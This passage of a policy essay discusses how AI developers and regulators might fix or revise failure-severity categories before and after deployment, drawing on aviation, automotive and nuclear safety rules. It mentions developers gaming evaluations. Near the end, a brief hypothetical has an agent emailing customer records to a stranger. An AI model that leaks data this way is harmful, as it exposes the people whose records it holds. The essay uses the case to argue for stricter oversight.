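*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts the severity classes of the US military standard MIL-STD-882E to AI agents. A failure is critical if the agent produces materially incorrect results or misses significant findings. A person must then review the results before anyone relies on them. A failure is negligible if it has minimal effect on operations. Neither definition depends on how the agent went wrong.

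Developers can also create a class for unlisted failures and give it a limit. They can estimate how common such failures are with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If testers record 200 failures and six kinds appear only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs would then have an unlisted failure about once in 33,000 runs.

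This estimate holds only if ordinary use resembles the tests, and it doesn't measure how severe the new failure would be. It also depends on how testers sort the failures, since narrower categories leave more of them with only one failure.

ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers, covers harm that a vehicle causes without any malfunction, such as when it brakes hard for a shadow. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They search for unknown ones with varied simulations and long road tests, and keep watching for them after release.

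Under ISO 21448, engineers set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk before they validate a car, which lets them limit unknown dangers without listing them. This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot, because what people can ask it is much less restricted than what a car can encounter on the road.

Engineers cannot use any of these methods to design against a failure they have not imagined. For these failures, they have to rely on general protections, such as backups, restricted access and a way to stop the system.

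*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals develop categories of AI failure from the cases they review, rather than fixing them in advance. Reviewers would write open-ended notes on each case, group them into recurring patterns and revise the groups as new failures appeared. Only a four-part structure would be fixed, recording what triggered the failure, how it arose, how it affected care and what the hospital did about it. This approach suits a hospital that wants to learn from its cases, since its first categories may well be wrong. It would not suit a regulator checking whether a hospital had stayed within a limit, because revising a category could change the result.

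Developers can combine the two approaches by drawing up categories from one set of failures, freezing them, and then counting failures in new data. *No Task Fails Every Time* used four models to develop its methods and left those models out of its main results. The remaining models were run last, and each one's results were read only once, after all its runs had finished.

### Models with no fixed function

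Engineers can classify an airplane's failures in advance because they know what the airplane is for. A general-purpose model can help a child with homework or a doctor with a diagnosis, so the same mistake may be harmless in one case and deadly in another.

Khlaaf answers this objection by extending the concept of an operational design domain from driverless cars to AI in general. The domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. She compares a general-purpose model to a "generic" vehicle. Aviation regulators approve particular designs under specific requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. She therefore wants a separate assessment for each use of a model.

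Her version of the design domain has five parts: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or race, and assets such as money or data. Assessors go through every part and consider how the parts could interact to create a hazard. Her sample lists contain 17 applications, eight groups of people, six parts of the system, 19 characteristics and seven assets. Choosing one item from each list gives about 108,500 combinations, or about 6,400 if the application is already known. Assessors could dismiss most of these quickly, but assessing even one application thoroughly takes a lot of work.

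This answer works well if the company that deploys a model can control how people use it. For example, a hospital can build a tool that accepts only chest X-rays. The company behind a public chatbot can declare medical advice outside its design domain, but people will ask for it anyway. Ziosi and colleagues say that assessments have to look beyond intended uses, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A chatbot's design domain should therefore include everything that people can be expected to ask, even what its terms of service prohibit. That domain is so large that a developer may be able to fix only the severity classes for all of it before deployment.

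### Lists that invite box-ticking

One risk of fixed categories is that companies may game thresholds or definitions to reduce their regulatory burden, as Ziosi and colleagues warn. Fixed categories also don't guarantee strict oversight. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Ebers, who finds that the EU AI Act's risk tiers are inflexible but that providers largely certify themselves.

Failure categories are easiest to game when they list specific behaviors. If developers know that evaluators will ask a model for instructions to make a particular poison, they can train it to refuse that request and leave similar ones untouched. Categories defined by effects are harder to game, because a death counts whatever request led to it. However, tests before deployment can measure only what a model does, not what harm would follow, so developers may still be able to game the tests.

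*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* suggests that independent bodies should keep some test questions under controlled access. This would prevent developers from training a model on the exact questions, but they could still prepare it for questions of the same general type.

It also helps to treat a fixed list as a minimum, as the FAA does with its numerical limits and as OpenAI promised to do with its release tests after the sycophancy episode. Abolishing the list would end box-ticking, but outsiders would find it harder to show that a developer had skipped a test.

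### Models that change after release

A developer may update a model several times a year, so a classification that was right at release can soon be out of date. If only the model has changed, repeating the tests corrects this. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after any material update, based on the same failure limit and range of inputs.

It is harder to decide what to do when the categories themselves need to change. Ziosi and colleagues describe a tension between setting objectives early and revising them continually, and they list managing it as one of the field's open problems.

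For now, AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to fix failure categories before deployment. OpenAI says it will update its governance framework as its processes and regulatory requirements change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may revise their policies as they learn more about the risks. Such revisions may well be improvements, but a developer that can rewrite its categories at any time can also loosen one that its next model would fail.

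*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a simple way to revise criteria without hiding the old ones. The researchers were concerned that criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword, so they saved their predictions and pass-or-fail criteria in a file before running any experiments. A program checks the file's digital fingerprint whenever someone changes the project. If the researchers find a genuine flaw in a criterion, they keep the original as the reference for every experiment they ran under it.

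### How aviation and nuclear power revise fixed categories

Regulated industries have long had to combine fixed rules with new knowledge. Under US federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 21.17), a new type of aircraft must generally meet the rules in force on the date the manufacturer applies for approval. These rules form the aircraft's certification basis. The FAA can add special conditions if a design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover.

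For an airliner, the application normally lasts five years. A manufacturer that needs longer may have to meet more recent rules. This gives engineers a stable target without letting them build to old rules indefinitely.

A certification basis can still become outdated when a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft type. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to a type the FAA first approved in 1967, so parts of the airplane had to meet only older rules.

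After approving an aircraft, the FAA relies on continuing airworthiness, the work of keeping aircraft safe throughout their service. Manufacturers must report certain failures, such as fires caused by faulty equipment. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same type, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect, repair or stop flying them. It can issue a directive for a failure that nobody had listed, and doing so leaves the severity classes and their limits unchanged. In 2024, the FAA made "hazardous" a separate class for new applications but did not reclassify every failure of the airplanes already in service.

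Since 1988, the backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109) has generally required the NRC to show, before it orders an improvement to an existing plant, that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. The rule exempts changes needed for adequate protection and changes that bring a plant back into compliance with its license. The NRC rewrote the rule after a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version in 1987 because that version could have allowed costs to influence what counted as adequate protection.

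The backfit rule protects reactor owners from repeated rule changes, but it can also slow down improvements. The balance should be different for AI because developers replace models much sooner than owners replace reactors. A reactor may run for 60 years, so exempting it from a new rule has consequences for decades. AI developers could apply new categories to their next model without leaving the old ones in force for long.

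### What to fix for AI and what to leave open

Developers and regulators could fix the parts of a classification that determine whether a system passes and leave open the parts that help engineers improve it. Touzet and colleagues likewise want developers to keep updating their risk models with new incidents and test results, even though regulators would set the limits in advance.

| Part of the classification | Before deployment | After deployment |
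|---|---|---|
| Severity classes, defined by effect | Fix | Revise for later models and keep the old version on record |
| Total allowed rate for each class | Fix where tests can check it | Tighten at any time; loosen only for later models, with outside approval |
| Unit of exposure | Fix | If it changes, report results in both units |
| Rule for when failures are of the same kind | Fix | If it changes, recount old failures under both rules |
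| List of failure modes | Make as complete as possible | Add to it at any time |
| Estimated probabilities | Estimate | Update after each test or incident |
| Safeguards | Choose according to severity | Strengthen at any time |

Testing can't confirm the failure rate for the most severe class of failures, so a developer could instead set before deployment the safeguards it will require, much as aviation does with development assurance for software. For deliberate misuse, it could specify in advance the skills, tools and time a test attacker will have.

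Unlisted failures need a default classification. Suppose an agent emails customer records to a stranger, and nobody knows at first whether the stranger has read them. The developer should assume the worst plausible effect and lower the severity only when it has evidence. Someone outside the product team should make that decision. Without a default, the failure could stay unclassified and not count toward any limit until the investigation ends.

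Under these rules, the company in the earlier example could still sort its 12 wrong deletions into three kinds to decide what to repair, but it would have to count all 12 against a single limit of five.
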